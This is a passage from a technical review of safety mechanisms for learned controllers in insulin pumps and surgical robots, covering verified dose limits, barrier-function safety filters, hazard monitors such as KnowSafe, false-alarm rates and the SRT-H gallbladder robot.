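Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification for every permitted input. The code that moderates doses in GlucOS is 25 lines long, which is short enough to verify. In contrast, the main dosing function of OpenAPS, an open-source system that many people with diabetes use, has 1,192 lines, 63 inputs and settings, and 90 branch points. The 25 lines are only part of the trusted code in GlucOS, which totals about 5,100 lines.

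The team proved 31 properties of eight functions, including that any two immediate doses are at least 4.2 minutes apart. They found nine bugs, seven of which let the software issue commands with invalid values, such as a negative dose or a duration of zero. All nine were in peripheral code such as user settings, not in the core dosing algorithms. No tool could translate between the app's programming language and the language of the proofs, so the team translated by hand and tested both versions, but they could still have missed a translation error.

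The proofs cover the program's calculations. They assume that the sensor and pump stay within their usual error limits, and they can't show that the body will respond as the specification assumes. Verified code will still calculate a dangerous dose if its estimate of insulin sensitivity is badly wrong.

### Seven users, one with automated dosing

Seven people with type 1 diabetes have used GlucOS in daily life, but only one of them used it to dose insulin. That person, "Bob", is Samuel King, one of the system's designers (UC Davis Health, 2025). The other six were students who used its warnings of approaching low glucose for two months. Their average time below 70 mg/dL fell from 2.7% to 1.6%, but there was no comparison group.

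Bob's time in range was 96.3% over 67 days with the reactive model and 97.2% over one week with the neural network. His time below 70 fell from 0.67% to zero. The gain in time in range is too small to credit to the neural network, because a single week can differ from the average by more than that. In his last week with the reactive model, his time in range was 91.9%. A blood test of his long-term glucose gave 5.8%, close to the 5.6% or lower of people without diabetes. But King had already reported a sensor-based estimate of 5.8% on the same measure for what appears to be the same person, using alerts and manual doses.

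The safety mechanisms intervened often. During the week with the neural network, the pump followed the network's command 39.9% of the time and the reactive model's 27.1% of the time. The two models agreed for the rest. Over a later 90-day period, the biological invariant failed 9% of the time. No failure lasted longer than 65 minutes, so GlucOS never reached the two-hour limit for switching to manual dosing. The researchers examined one week by hand and found that exercise had caused all five failures that week. By July 2025 Bob had replaced the neural network with rules similar to those of OpenAPS.

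Daily use also changed the design. The low-glucose warnings first ran in a separate app that needed the internet, to keep the trusted code small. One student then went canoeing without a connection and couldn't receive them, so the team moved the warnings into the trusted app, even though this added to its code. The students also wanted control over when the warnings sounded and how often they repeated, and five of the six changed the default settings.

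### Trusted backups and safety filters

Venugopalan and colleagues took the idea of pairing the two models from the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001. In a Simplex system, a complex controller runs most of the time, and a simple, trusted controller takes over if the controlled system nears a state that the simple one couldn't recover from. A car, for instance, has to start braking while there is still room to stop. An insulin-only pump can't reverse an overdose, so GlucOS has to limit insulin before delivering it.

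A safety filter changes the proposed action instead of switching controllers. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) surveys methods of this kind, which take the action that a controller wants and return a safe one. Many use a control barrier function, a number *h*(*x*) that the designer calculates from the state *x* of the plant and that is zero or more whenever the state is safe. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) equates safety with invariance, meaning that a plant that starts in a safe state stays in one. The filter achieves this by allowing only actions *u* that satisfy the barrier condition, given here in the form used in *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026):

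$$\nabla h(x)^{\top}\bigl(f(x)+B(x)u\bigr) \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

The left side is how fast *h* would change under the action, where *f* describes how the plant changes on its own and *B* describes the effect of the action. The right side limits how fast *h* may fall. The plant can approach the edge of the safe region quickly from far away, but must slow down as it gets closer and cannot cross it. The constant α sets how sharply it must slow.

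Suppose a warehouse robot has to stay at least one metre from a person who is standing still. If *h* is the distance minus one metre and α is 1 per second, the robot may approach at 2 metres per second from three metres away, at 0.5 from one and a half metres, and not at all from one metre. Among the actions that satisfy the condition, the filter chooses the one closest to the original proposal:

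$$u^*(x) = \arg\min_{u}\,\|u-u_{nom}(x)\|^2$$

If the controller proposes a speed of 2 metres per second from 1.5 metres away, the filter reduces it to 0.5 metres per second. From 5 metres away, the filter leaves the proposed speed unchanged.

This simple version works only if the action affects *h* immediately, so it doesn't suit insulin. A dose given now has almost no effect on how fast glucose is changing now. The term containing the action then drops out of the condition, and *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* points out that no action can enforce the condition without it. More elaborate barrier functions deal with this by also tracking how fast *h* is changing. For insulin, that means limiting the amount still active in the body as well as the glucose level.

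Predictive safety filters handle delay by simulating the future. They allow an action only if a backup plan could still keep the plant safe afterwards until it reaches a state known to be safe. This takes more computing, and the model has to be accurate for the whole length of the plan, which for insulin is several hours.

Filters can also disrupt the task. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses how a filter can make a system stop in the wrong place, repeat a cycle, or drift without limit. The warehouse robot could get stuck if the person stood exactly between it and its destination, because the permitted action closest to "drive forward" may be to stand still.

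A filter also protects only the quantities its designer included in *h*. An insulin pump whose filter only kept glucose above 70 could do so by never giving insulin, and the wearer would develop ketoacidosis. *When are safety filters safe?* (2025) links safety to minimum-phase conditions, which roughly require the rest of the system to settle while the filter controls the protected quantity.

### Designing for the worst case

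Robust optimisation gives a controller a safety reserve by choosing the action with the best result under the worst conditions that the designer considers plausible. Take again the wearer with a glucose of 250 mg/dL and a target of 110, and suppose the designer knows only that one unit lowers glucose by some amount *s* between 50 and 75. (As before, this is not dosing advice.) The robust dose solves

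$$\min_u \max_{50\le s\le 75} |250 - su - 110|$$

The calculated dose is 2.24 units, which brings glucose to 138 if the wearer's sensitivity is normal and to 82 if exercise has raised it. The ordinary dose of 2.8 units would have brought glucose to 110 and 40, respectively.

The reserve reduces performance on ordinary days. If the wearer is unusually sensitive on one day in 20, the ordinary dose misses the target by an average of 3.5 mg/dL, while the robust dose misses by 28 mg/dL every day. The reserve is often still worthwhile for insulin, because an underdose is much easier to correct than an overdose. A designer could also penalise low glucose more heavily than high, as some research controllers do, which would reduce the dose further.

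If one unit lowered glucose by 100, which is outside the chosen range, the robust dose would lower the wearer's glucose to 26. Widening the range to include this case would reduce the dose to about 1.9 units and leave glucose near 157 on an ordinary day. A pump designed to cover every imaginable condition would hardly treat high glucose.

### Pessimism about poorly covered actions

Offline reinforcement learning uses past records to estimate which actions lead to good long-term results. This avoids experiments on patients, but a controller that picks the action with the highest estimated value will tend to pick actions whose value it has overestimated. The largest overestimates are usually for actions that appear only a few times in the records.

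Pessimistic methods subtract a penalty for poor coverage. In a simple version, the controller chooses the action *a* in state *x* that gives the highest value of

$$\hat{Q}(x,a) - \beta\, U(x,a)$$

where *Q̂* is the estimated long-term value, *U* is the uncertainty of that estimate, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that in similar situations clinicians gave 2 units 400 times, with an average outcome score of 0.70, and 4 units four times, with an average of 0.80. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard errors of the averages are 0.01 and 0.1. With a penalty of two standard errors, the scores become 0.68 and 0.60, and the controller gives 2 units.

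The drawback is that the controller stays close to past practice. It never tries 4 units, so it would gather no evidence that they were better even if they were. A larger β protects better against records of lucky outcomes but leaves less room to improve on the clinicians.

Pessimism also doesn't correct for plentiful but misleading records. The deep model that learned that carbohydrates lower glucose had probably seen many meals, so a penalty based on the amount of data would have been small. *U* measures how little data supports an estimate, but this model's error came from the limits of what its data could show about cause and effect.

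A learned controller can also have a conventional backup, as in Simplex. *Operational Safety in Human-in-the-loop Human-in-the-plant Autonomous Systems* (Banerjee, Maity and colleagues, 2024) describes a form of safe reinforcement learning that starts from a conventional controller and returns to it whenever the learned estimate of future value falls below a threshold. Banerjee, Maity and colleagues object that such methods don't account for what the user does.

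### Users who react to the controller

Designers usually treat a person's inputs as random disturbances with a known distribution, like wind on an aircraft. Banerjee and colleagues argue that this is wrong for systems such as insulin pumps, because users respond to what the system has done. A safety proof that assumes an "average user" whose actions arrive at random may therefore not hold for a real user.

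In their example, a controller has a proof of safety under the usual assumption. The user eats 100 g of carbohydrate and takes the 2 units that the pump recommends. The controller would bring glucose back to 120 mg/dL in about three hours. But the user has learned from clinicians that glucose should be in range two hours after a meal, sees a reading above 300, and calculates a correction using a sensitivity of 20 mg/dL per unit:

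$$\frac{300-120}{20} = 9 \text{ units}$$

The extra insulin causes hypoglycaemia. The user eats 15 g of carbohydrate to treat it, glucose rises above 180 mg/dL, and the user may then take another correction. Each step is a reasonable response to the last, but together they can keep glucose swinging until someone suspends the automation.

Users can also influence the controller through the information they give it. Someone who finds the pump too cautious might report a meal they haven't eaten to get more insulin. If the pump learns from its records, its estimate of how much meals raise this person's glucose may become too low, and it may then give too little insulin for real meals. That gives the user a reason to report more false meals. A model that treats meal reports as random noise cannot represent this feedback.

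Banerjee and colleagues instead model the user, the body and the controller as one system. They used records from 20 people who each wore a commercial automated pump for 22 weeks. These people took an average of about 261 manual correction doses without a meal, or more than one a day. One part of the model describes how likely a small, medium or large meal is to follow another. A second uses average glucose, active insulin and carbohydrates to predict the insulin dose that the user will take. The method then works out which user actions are likely enough to plan for, and trains a neural network to find a controller and a barrier function that account for those actions.

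*Synthesizing Operationally Safe Controllers* (Banerjee, Lamrani and Gupta, 2025) applies the approach to a car's automatic braking as well as to insulin delivery. Their main theorem is that the controller meets its safety requirements with probability at least *p*, as long as the user's actions stay within the set that the model covers for that *p*. Covering rarer actions makes a suitable barrier function harder to find, and one may not exist.

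The 2024 paper compares the new controller with two standard ones, PID and model predictive control, on five simulated subjects. PID bases each dose on the current glucose error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. Model predictive control simulates the coming hours and chooses the doses with the best predicted result.

| Controller | In range (70–180 mg/dL) | Above 180 | Below 70 | Below 54 |
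|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 68.2% | 27.4% | 4.4% | 1.0% |
| Model predictive control | 81.2% | 11.9% | 6.8% | 2.6% |
| New controller | 81% | 16% | 3% | 0% |

Compared with model predictive control, the new controller more than halved the time with low glucose but increased the time with high glucose, which is a sensible trade-off for insulin. However, the results come from only five simulated subjects, and training took 22 hours on an ordinary processor, which could be a burden if every user needed their own controller.

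A harder problem is that the model of the user came from people wearing a different pump. If users react to the controller, as Banerjee and colleagues convincingly argue, then replacing it will probably change how they react. A test with real users would have to update the model as their habits changed. The barrier function is also a trained neural network, so good results at the states used in training do not prove that the condition holds at every state between them.

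### What if the safety model is wrong?

A common objection to all these designs is that the safety limit also comes from a model. The reactive model in GlucOS assumes an insulin sensitivity, a barrier function needs equations for the plant, robust optimisation needs a range of conditions, and the joint approach needs a model of the user. Any of these could be wrong in the same unfamiliar situation where the learned controller fails.

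A safety model can be much simpler than the controller it limits, because it only has to separate dangerous actions from acceptable ones, not find the best one. People can also list and check its assumptions. These are good reasons to prefer 25 lines of verified code to a neural network as the final limit on a dose, but the assumptions may still be false.

Designers can also leave a margin for error. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a system subject to disturbances stays within a region somewhat larger than the safe one. A designer could therefore set the lower glucose limit at 90 mg/dL so that the larger region still stays above 70. To choose that margin, the designer still has to estimate how large the disturbances can be.

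Another option is a controller that needs no model of the patient's metabolism. Basu, Das and Jagtap (2026) propose one that is computationally light enough to run on a wearable device. It is guaranteed to keep glucose within set bounds, provided that meal sizes and errors in estimating the patient's state stay within assumed limits. These assumptions are weaker and easier to check than a full model of the body, though an unusually large meal could still violate them.

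The biological invariant instead tests the safety model against the wearer's body during use. Hazard monitors such as KnowSafe, which try to predict danger from a dose, can add a further check. But the invariant relies on the same glucose sensor as the two dosing models. If the sensor constantly reads 60 mg/dL too high, both models propose too much insulin, and the allowance compares one wrong dose with another. The invariant cannot detect this error because it uses only changes in glucose, and a constant error cancels out. The reactive model could then hold the reading at a target of 110 mg/dL while the wearer's true glucose was 50. Venugopalan and colleagues explicitly assume that sensors stay within their normal error limits, so they do not claim that their design covers this case.

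Protection against a faulty sensor has to come from something that doesn't depend on that sensor. The pump's maximum rate is one such limit, but a loose one. If the background rate is one unit an hour and the maximum is four times that, a pump running at its maximum for eight hours overnight would deliver 24 units too many.

The insulin itself could also respond to glucose, as in the wearable device presented in *An AI embedded Wearable Dual Closed Loop Insulin* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The device pairs glucose-responsive insulin with an algorithm that controls the pump, so the chemistry provides a second safeguard if the algorithm or sensor is wrong (Nanowerk, *Dual closed-loop insulin system adds chemical safeguard to protect against dangerous overdoses*, 2026). In diabetic rats, the combination reduced hypoglycaemia from 4.01% to 0.52%.

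## How can a monitor catch a dangerous insulin dose in time?

The check that Venugopalan and colleagues built into GlucOS reacts only after glucose has fallen too far. To prevent this harm, a monitor has to check each dose before the pump delivers it. The monitor has time to do this because doses are at least five minutes apart and a wrong dose usually takes hours to become dangerous.

The monitor needs to relate the dose to the patient's current state. Two units may be right for someone whose glucose is 250 mg/dL and dangerous for someone at 100 who still has insulin active from dinner, so a simple cap on the dose isn't enough.

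### Rules from a hazard analysis

In *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems*, Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) built a monitor that sits between the dosing software and the pump. It reads only the sensor data and the proposed command, so it can be added to a controller whose inner workings are unknown.

They began with the accidents they wanted to prevent, which were the complications of low and high glucose, and with the two hazards that lead to them, too much insulin and too little. They described the patient's state by four quantities: glucose, active insulin, and how fast each is changing. They sorted the controller's commands into four kinds: increase the insulin, decrease it, stop it, or leave it as it is. Working through the combinations of state and command gave them twelve rules. One of them is

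$$G<G^*,\quad \dot G<0,\quad \dot I<0,\quad I>\beta \;\Rightarrow\; \text{do not increase insulin}$$

Here *G* is glucose, *G*\* the target, *I* the active insulin, and a dot marks a rate of change. In words, the pump must not give more insulin if glucose is below target and falling and more than β units are still active, even though the active insulin is wearing off. The researchers wrote the rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how measurements change over time, so a computer can check them at every cycle.

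The hazard analysis supplies the form of each rule but not the value of β. To find it, the researchers injected faults into a simulated controller and collected the runs that ended in a hazard. For each such run, let *r* be the margin by which the rule covers it, which for the rule above is *I* − β. The method chooses the β that covers every hazardous run and makes the average of this loss as small as possible:

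$$L(r) = e^{-r} + r - \frac{1}{1+e^{-2r}}$$

The loss rises steeply when *r* is negative, meaning the rule misses a run, and more gently when the rule is looser than necessary. For example, if three increases in insulin led to hypoglycaemia, with 1.5, 1.9 and 2.4 units active at the time, the best threshold is about 1.4 units.

For example, a wearer's glucose might be 95 mg/dL and falling, with a target of 110 mg/dL and 1.8 units of insulin still active. If the controller orders more insulin, the monitor raises an alarm and the pump delivers none. If only 0.6 units were active, the monitor would allow the same order.

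### Results with injected faults

Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues tested the monitor on two simulators. One ran the open-source OpenAPS controller on models of 10 real adults, and the other ran a simpler controller on 10 virtual patients from the UVA-Padova simulator, which the FDA accepts for tests before clinical trials. Each run simulated about 12 hours overnight, without food or exercise. The researchers injected 882 temporary faults per patient, such as freezing a glucose value, setting the insulin rate to its maximum, or adding an error to a variable.

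With OpenAPS, about a third of the faults led to a hazard, but this share ranged from 7% to 92% across patients. On average, the hazard came three hours after the fault. The researchers compared their monitor with general medical guidelines, a model that predicts glucose one step ahead, and three kinds of learned classifier. The F1 score in the table combines missed hazards and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for OpenAPS and the second for UVA-Padova.

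| Monitor | F1 score | Hazard-free runs with a false alarm | Hazards prevented | New hazards caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules with learned thresholds | 0.97, 0.98 | 12%, 10% | 54.0% | 8 |
| Recurrent network | 0.88, 0.94 | 24%, 17% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Simple neural network | 0.86, 0.67 | 25%, 12% | 39.0% | 177 |
| Decision tree | 0.81, 0.62 | 56%, nearly 100% | 40.3% | 227 |
| One-step prediction | 0.73, 0.96 | Not reported | 4.3% | 123 |
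| Medical guidelines | 0.73, 0.41 | Not reported | Not tested | Not tested |

The rules gave about two hours' warning on average, at least 1.6 hours more than the guidelines or the one-step prediction. The learned classifiers warned about 40 minutes earlier than the rules but did not prevent more hazards, because they also "corrected" many harmless doses. The correction was crude. It gave no insulin if the monitor predicted low blood sugar and a fixed large dose if it predicted high blood sugar. The researchers note that using a pump that delivers only insulin also limits how many hazards any monitor can prevent.

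The monitor's accuracy depends heavily on having dangerous examples from the same patient. When the researchers learned the thresholds from fault-free runs, the monitor gave no alarm in 9% of the hazardous simulations. For three patients whose thresholds came from other people's data, it missed between 21% and 28% of hazards, up from at most 2%. Nobody can deliberately cause insulin faults in a real person to collect examples, so a real wearer would need a good simulation of that person, and any errors in the simulation would affect the thresholds.

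### Replacing the unsafe dose

A monitor that predicts a hazard two hours ahead leaves time to plan a response, which is better than using a fixed one. *KnowSafe* (Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that plans a way back to safe glucose levels and sends the pump the doses needed to get there.

KnowSafe forecasts glucose with two neural networks, one for the next half hour and one for the next two hours. If either forecast leaves the range from 70 to 180 mg/dL, KnowSafe uses the time until then as the deadline for a correction. A planning algorithm from robotics then builds a tree of possible glucose paths from the current state. It discards branches where glucose enters the unsafe range or changes faster than set limits, and picks the shortest path that reaches the target region. A third network converts this path into a series of doses. Its training penalised doses that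 broke the correction rules, such as the rule to stop insulin when glucose is below target and falling while active insulin is high and rising. If glucose strays too far from the planned path, KnowSafe makes a new plan.

The tests used the same two simulators, again with 882 faults per patient and no meals. Without a monitor, glucose left the safe range in 6,545 of 17,640 runs. KnowSafe prevented this in 92.8% of those runs, compared with 50.9% for rules alone and 52.7% for the same design without the built-in medical knowledge. Glucose still fell below 70 in 44 runs, but never below 65, and in the remaining failures it rose too high. KnowSafe stepped in unnecessarily in 5.4% of the 11,095 harmless runs and caused no new hazard in them.

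Other methods tested in the paper came closer to KnowSafe. A version that kept KnowSafe's forecasts but used a single network instead of planning to choose each dose prevented 88.5% of the hazards, so planning added about four percentage points. A method adapted from drone control prevented 85.4% but raised false alarms in 97% of the harmless runs.

The 92.8% covers both accidental faults and attacks, because the same injected errors represent both. For example, a frozen glucose value could come from a software bug or from someone blocking the pump's wireless link. Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knows how KnowSafe works and pauses the attack whenever the next step would set off an alarm. Glucose then stayed in range in every run with KnowSafe, but left the range in 5,026 runs with a one-step model as the monitor. This attacker could only pause attacks already on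 the list, but someone with the same knowledge might design a new one.

To catch attacks on the sensor, KnowSafe relies on a separate detector that compares each reading with a forecast from earlier readings and adds up the differences. Under these attacks, KnowSafe's success rate fell to 88.7%, and the share of runs with glucose below 70 mg/dL rose from 0.7% to 3.5%. Such a detector would probably miss a sensor that has read 60 mg/dL too high since the wearer put it on, because its readings are consistent with its earlier ones.

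All the results on preventing hazards come from simulation. The researchers could test only the forecasts on records from real people, where the typical error was 6.3 mg/dL in a clinical trial's data and 7.7 mg/dL in data from OpenAPS users. One of KnowSafe's built-in limits is that glucose rises by at most 3 mg/dL in five minutes. This is likely to cause difficulty after meals, when glucose often rises faster, but the simulated nights avoided that situation.

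### Patients unlike those in training

Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues trained their networks separately for each virtual patient and say that a change in the patient's body would require retraining. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, studied eight reinforcement-learning methods designed to respect safety limits. The methods recommend mealtime doses and snacks on top of a fixed background rate of insulin. The researchers trained each method on one virtual patient per age group and type of diabetes, then tested it on nine others without retraining. Seven of the eight lost between 8 and 13 percentage points of time in range on the new patients, and the eighth performed poorly on all patients.

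Kwon and colleagues then added a shield that forecasts glucose for each of the most likely doses. The forecaster combines several basic patterns of glucose change and finds the mix for a new patient from that person's recent readings, without retraining. If the forecast for a dose falls below 80 mg/dL, the shield makes the controller much less likely to choose that dose. This threshold is 10 mg/dL above the usual limit of 70 to allow for forecasting errors. If the forecast has at least a 1 − α probability of never overestimating glucose by more than 10 mg/dL, a dose that passes the check keeps glucose at 70 or above with at least that probability.

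In type 1 diabetes, the shield raised time in range by 3 to 8 points for six of the methods and had almost no effect on the other two. A shield with fixed rules often made glucose control worse. Its large corrections for high glucose caused lows, which triggered advice to eat, and glucose rose again.

The guarantee does not cover glucose levels between 60 and 80 mg/dL. Kwon and colleagues switch the forecast check off in that range because small errors there made it repeatedly recommend sugar. A fixed rule blocks insulin and calls for carbohydrate, but only below 60, so neither safeguard constrains the learned controller between 60 and 80. They also warn that an unannounced meal or sudden stress could invalidate the forecasts. All of their tests were simulations.

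### Forecasts with a range

A glucose forecast of 75 mg/dL is less safe than it looks if the true value could easily be 60. *Predictive Monitoring with Logic-Calibrated Uncertainty for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) introduced signal temporal logic with uncertainty, which extends the rule language to forecasts that come as a range. It can express whether all, some or none of the range satisfies a rule. *Quantitative Predictive Monitoring and Control for Safe Human-Machine Interaction* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) added a measure of how far the forecast is from breaking the rule.

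Their forecaster is a Bayesian recurrent network, which processes the past half hour of glucose readings, meals and doses in sequence. It predicts the next half hour 30 times with different connections randomly switched off, much as in Monte Carlo dropout, and the spread of the answers gives a 95% range for each moment. The monitor checks these ranges against a rule such as "glucose always stays above 70":

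$$\Box_{[0,30]}\,(G>70)$$

The box means "at every moment", here for the next 30 minutes. Suppose the range is 60 to 80 mg/dL at one moment and 40 to 65 at a later one. Subtracting 70 gives margins of −10 to +10 and −30 to −5. Because the rule has to hold throughout, the monitor takes the lowest lower bound and the lowest upper bound, which gives −30 to −5, so even the best case breaks the rule by 5 mg/dL.

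The controller adjusts the insulin according to the worst case. It cuts the background rate by 20% if the margin is between 0 and −20, and stops it if the margin is below −20. For predicted highs, it raises the rate by 20% or 50%.

Dong and colleagues tested this on 30 virtual patients. The comparison is with a monitor that applies the rules to the average forecast only.

| Virtual patients | Warning, average forecast only | Warning, with range | Time in range, ordinary controller | Time in range, adjusted controller |
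|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 1.2 minutes | 23.0 minutes | 90.9% | 96.3% |
| Adolescents | 9.2 minutes | 23.1 minutes | 80.9% | 85.2% |
| Children | 10.6 minutes | 18.7 minutes | 63.6% | 74.8% |

The logic may contribute less to the longer warning than it appears to. An alarm that goes off when the bottom of the range reaches 70 will nearly always come before one that goes off when the average does. A monitor that compared the average with 85 would also warn early, but the paper does not include one. For adolescents, the F1 score fell from 0.78 to 0.71, which suggests that gaining some of the extra warning time reduced accuracy. The number of separate high and low episodes fell in all three groups, but only the drop for adults was statistically significant.

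A warning 23 minutes before a predicted low gives someone who is awake enough time to eat sugar, but it leaves little time for a pump to help by stopping insulin. At a background rate of one unit an hour, stopping for 23 minutes withholds about 0.4 units. That would leave the glucose of the wearer in the earlier examples roughly 19 mg/dL higher, but most of that effect would come after the predicted low.

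No people took part in the experiments, although the paper's title refers to human-machine interaction. The paper's other case is a driving simulation in which the monitor predicts hard braking and sharp acceleration. The monitor gave 1.5 to 1.7 seconds of warning instead of less than half a second.

### Faults that nobody listed

The monitors described so far look for outcomes that someone has defined as dangerous, but a fault can exist for some time before it produces one. Maity, Banerjee and Gupta (2023), in *Detection of Unknown-Unknowns in Human-in-Loop Human-in-Plant Systems*, describe an insulin-cartridge fault in Medtronic's 670G pump that reduced delivery without appearing in the pump's log. This was a hardware fault, unrelated to machine learning. The wearer would see only high glucose and might reasonably take a correction dose, or report a meal they hadn't eaten to get more insulin.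 If the blocked insulin then came through, the combined dose could cause severe hypoglycaemia.

Their idea is to watch the relation between insulin and glucose rather than glucose itself. They use a simple physical model with three equations, in which each variable is the change from its starting value:

$$\dot i = -n\,i + p_4u_1$$
$$\dot i_s = -p_1 i_s + p_2(i-i_b)$$
$$\dot G = -G_b\, i_s - p_3 G + u_2/V$$

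The first equation describes insulin in the blood, *i*, which rises with delivery, *u*₁, and clears over time. The second describes its passage into the tissues, *i_s*, and the third describes glucose, which falls in response and rises with food, *u*₂. The other letters are coefficients, which a specially structured neural network estimates from the records even though the sensor measures only glucose. When a cartridge is partly blocked, the log records insulin that the body never received, and the equations can fit the data only if the coefficients change.

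The monitor scores a new set of coefficients ω by its largest relative departure from the reference values:

$$\rho = \max_i \left|\frac{\omega_i-\omega_i^{ref}}{\omega_i^{ref}}\right| - 0.01$$

Fault-free runs gave a normal range of about −0.02 to 0.04 for the monitor's score. Maity and colleagues then simulated ten blockages that held back 20% to 80% of the insulin for 50 to 150 minutes, half of them combined with a falsely reported meal. The scores were between 0.27 and 0.58, so the monitor detected all ten, and glucose had not yet fallen below 70 in any of them.

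The gap between normal and faulty runs is wide, but the normal range comes from only twelve runs, six for its average and six for its spread. By the conformal formula given earlier, six calibration runs cannot guarantee a false alarm rate below one in seven, and the paper aims for 5%. No fault-free runs were left to measure the actual false alarm rate. A larger doubt is whether the monitor would work on real patients, because the virtual patient's coefficients never changed. In the earlier worked example, exercise raised insulin sensitivity by half, and a change of that size could look just like a blocked cartridge.

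Estimating such coefficients from real data is feasible. *Accelerated Digital Twin Learning for Edge AI* (2025) fitted a similar model to 14 records from people with type 1 diabetes, each with 200 readings over 16 hours and 40 minutes. If a monitor needs a record that long, it may detect a failing cartridge but will be too late to catch a single bad dose. *Model Recovery at the Edge under Resource Constraints for Physical AI* (2025) argues for fitting the model on the device, because sending the data to a remote server can use up most of the time available for a response.

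Two of the same researchers have since tried to detect a deviation in real use. Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta (2026), in *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security*, looked for meals the wearer had not reported to an automated pump. They turned glucose and insulin records into greyscale images and used snacks eaten without a mealtime dose to train a separate image classifier for each of five people, instead of fitting a physical model as before.

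The classifiers were right 60% to 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. These figures may be too high, because the hundreds of images per person came from only 7 to 18 snacks. If images of one snack appeared in both the training and the test data, the classifier may partly have recognised that snack. The images also include up to two hours of data after eating, so a detection could come after most of the rise in glucose. Unreported meals are also not really unknown unknowns, since designers of insulin pumps expect them. The result still helps measure how much harder real records are to classify than simulated ones.

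### What each monitor needs beforehand

| Monitor | Needed in advance | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Rules with learned thresholds | A list of hazards, and dangerous runs for each patient | Simulated patients |
| KnowSafe | The same, plus correction rules and limits on how fast glucose changes | Simulated patients; forecasts also on real records |
| Forecast shield | A safe range, a trained forecaster, and the patient's recent readings | Simulated patients |
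| Temporal-logic monitor | A safe range, and past data that resemble the next half hour | Simulated patients and drivers |
| Coefficient check | The form of the physical equations, and fault-free runs | A simulated patient |
| Image classifier | Labelled examples of the deviation | Records from five people |

The coefficient check requires the least knowledge of what might go wrong, so it is the best candidate for catching a fault that nobody has imagined. But its alarm gives little guidance on how to respond. More insulin may be the right response if the wearer's body has become less sensitive to it, but the worst one if the cartridge is blocked. The rules of Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues at least distinguish too much insulin from too little, so a designer can attach a response to each.

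These methods could run side by side, but all of them depend on the same glucose sensor.

### How many false alarms a day?

A false alarm rate of 1% sounds low. With a reading every five minutes, a monitor makes 288 checks a day, so the expected number of false alarms is

$$288 \times 0.01 = 2.88$$

or about three a day and 86 a month. If the controller orders one truly dangerous dose a month and the monitor catches it, only one alarm in 87 is real. People who hear that many false alarms tend to stop responding to them.

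If false alarms were independent, only about one day in 18 would pass without one, but in practice they tend to cluster. The rules of Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues had a false alarm rate of about 1% per reading on the OpenAPS simulator. Independent errors at that rate would cause a false alarm on 78% of simulated nights, which have 150 readings each, but only 12% of the hazard-free runs had one. Rates per night or per day are therefore more informative than rates per reading. At the rates in these simulations, a wearer could expect six or seven false alarms a month from the learned rules and about three from KnowSafe. There would probably be more on days with meals and exercise.

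One way to reduce false alarms is to wait for two alarms in a row. If errors were independent and affected 1% of readings, this would cut false alarms to about one every 35 days and delay the response by only five minutes. But a compressed sensor or a badly estimated meal affects many readings in a row, so the real improvement would be smaller.

To limit false alarms to one a month, a designer needs a false-alarm rate of about one in 8,640 readings. Calibrating on each day's highest score is easier, and the conformal method then requires at least 29 normal days of data from the wearer. The limit would hold only for days like those 29, so a first bout of flu or a first long hike could still set off the alarm.

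## How can a surgical robot's failure be caught within seconds?

A wrong insulin dose usually takes hours to become dangerous, but a surgical instrument can tear or burn tissue as soon as it moves. In most robotic surgery a surgeon still commands every movement, but learned controllers have begun to perform parts of operations on animals and animal organs. A monitor for these controllers has to work as fast as the instruments move.

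### Clipping and cutting without a surgeon

*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a da Vinci robot that carried out part of a gallbladder removal with nobody at the console. It placed three clips on the duct that drains the gallbladder, cut the duct, and then did the same to the artery. Axel Krieger, one of the researchers, told Science Friday that this is one of about three large parts of the operation.

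SRT-H has two learned models. Every three seconds, a planner takes the endoscope's five latest images and outputs the next step in words, such as "grab gallbladder". It also outputs a flag that shows whether the robot needs to correct a mistake and, if so, an instruction such as "move right arm to the right". A second model turns the chosen instruction and the camera images into about two seconds of movement, according to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the research.

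Both models learned by imitation. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data, more than 18,000 recordings made on organs from 34 pigs. Two research assistants, trained by a surgical resident, controlled the robot. In some recordings they deliberately started with an instrument in the wrong place and then showed how to recover. These recordings cover some of the situations that would be missing if the robot only copied correct movements. The team also fine-tuned the planner with a version of DAgger.

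The robot completed all 17 steps on each of eight new organs. ZME Science reports that it corrected itself about six times per organ, or roughly once every three steps. In one case shown on the project page for *SRT-H*, the planner redirected the clip applier to one tube when it was heading for both.

The usual 95% confidence interval for eight successes out of eight includes true failure rates of up to 37%. People had also exposed the duct and artery beforehand, and they loaded the clips and changed the tools during the procedure. A third robotic arm held the organ still, and the tissue did not bleed or move with breathing.

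The correction flag is a kind of failure monitor, and it was right 95% of the time. The planner chose the right type of correction 70% of the time, but it could try again three seconds later. Trying again can fix a missed grasp, but it can't undo a cut through the wrong tube.

### Operations on live animals

Robots had operated on living animals before SRT-H. An earlier system, STAR, operated on four live pigs in 2022, using specially marked tissue and a fixed surgical plan, according to Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig*. More recently, *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* reported a system that controlled the surgeon's view throughout operations on living tissue.

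In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained a robot controller to operate on live rabbits. They attached motion sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations on four rabbits. The controller then operated on four others, cutting tissue with an electric current (electrosurgery). A supervising surgeon pressed a key to tell the robot which phase of the operation came next.

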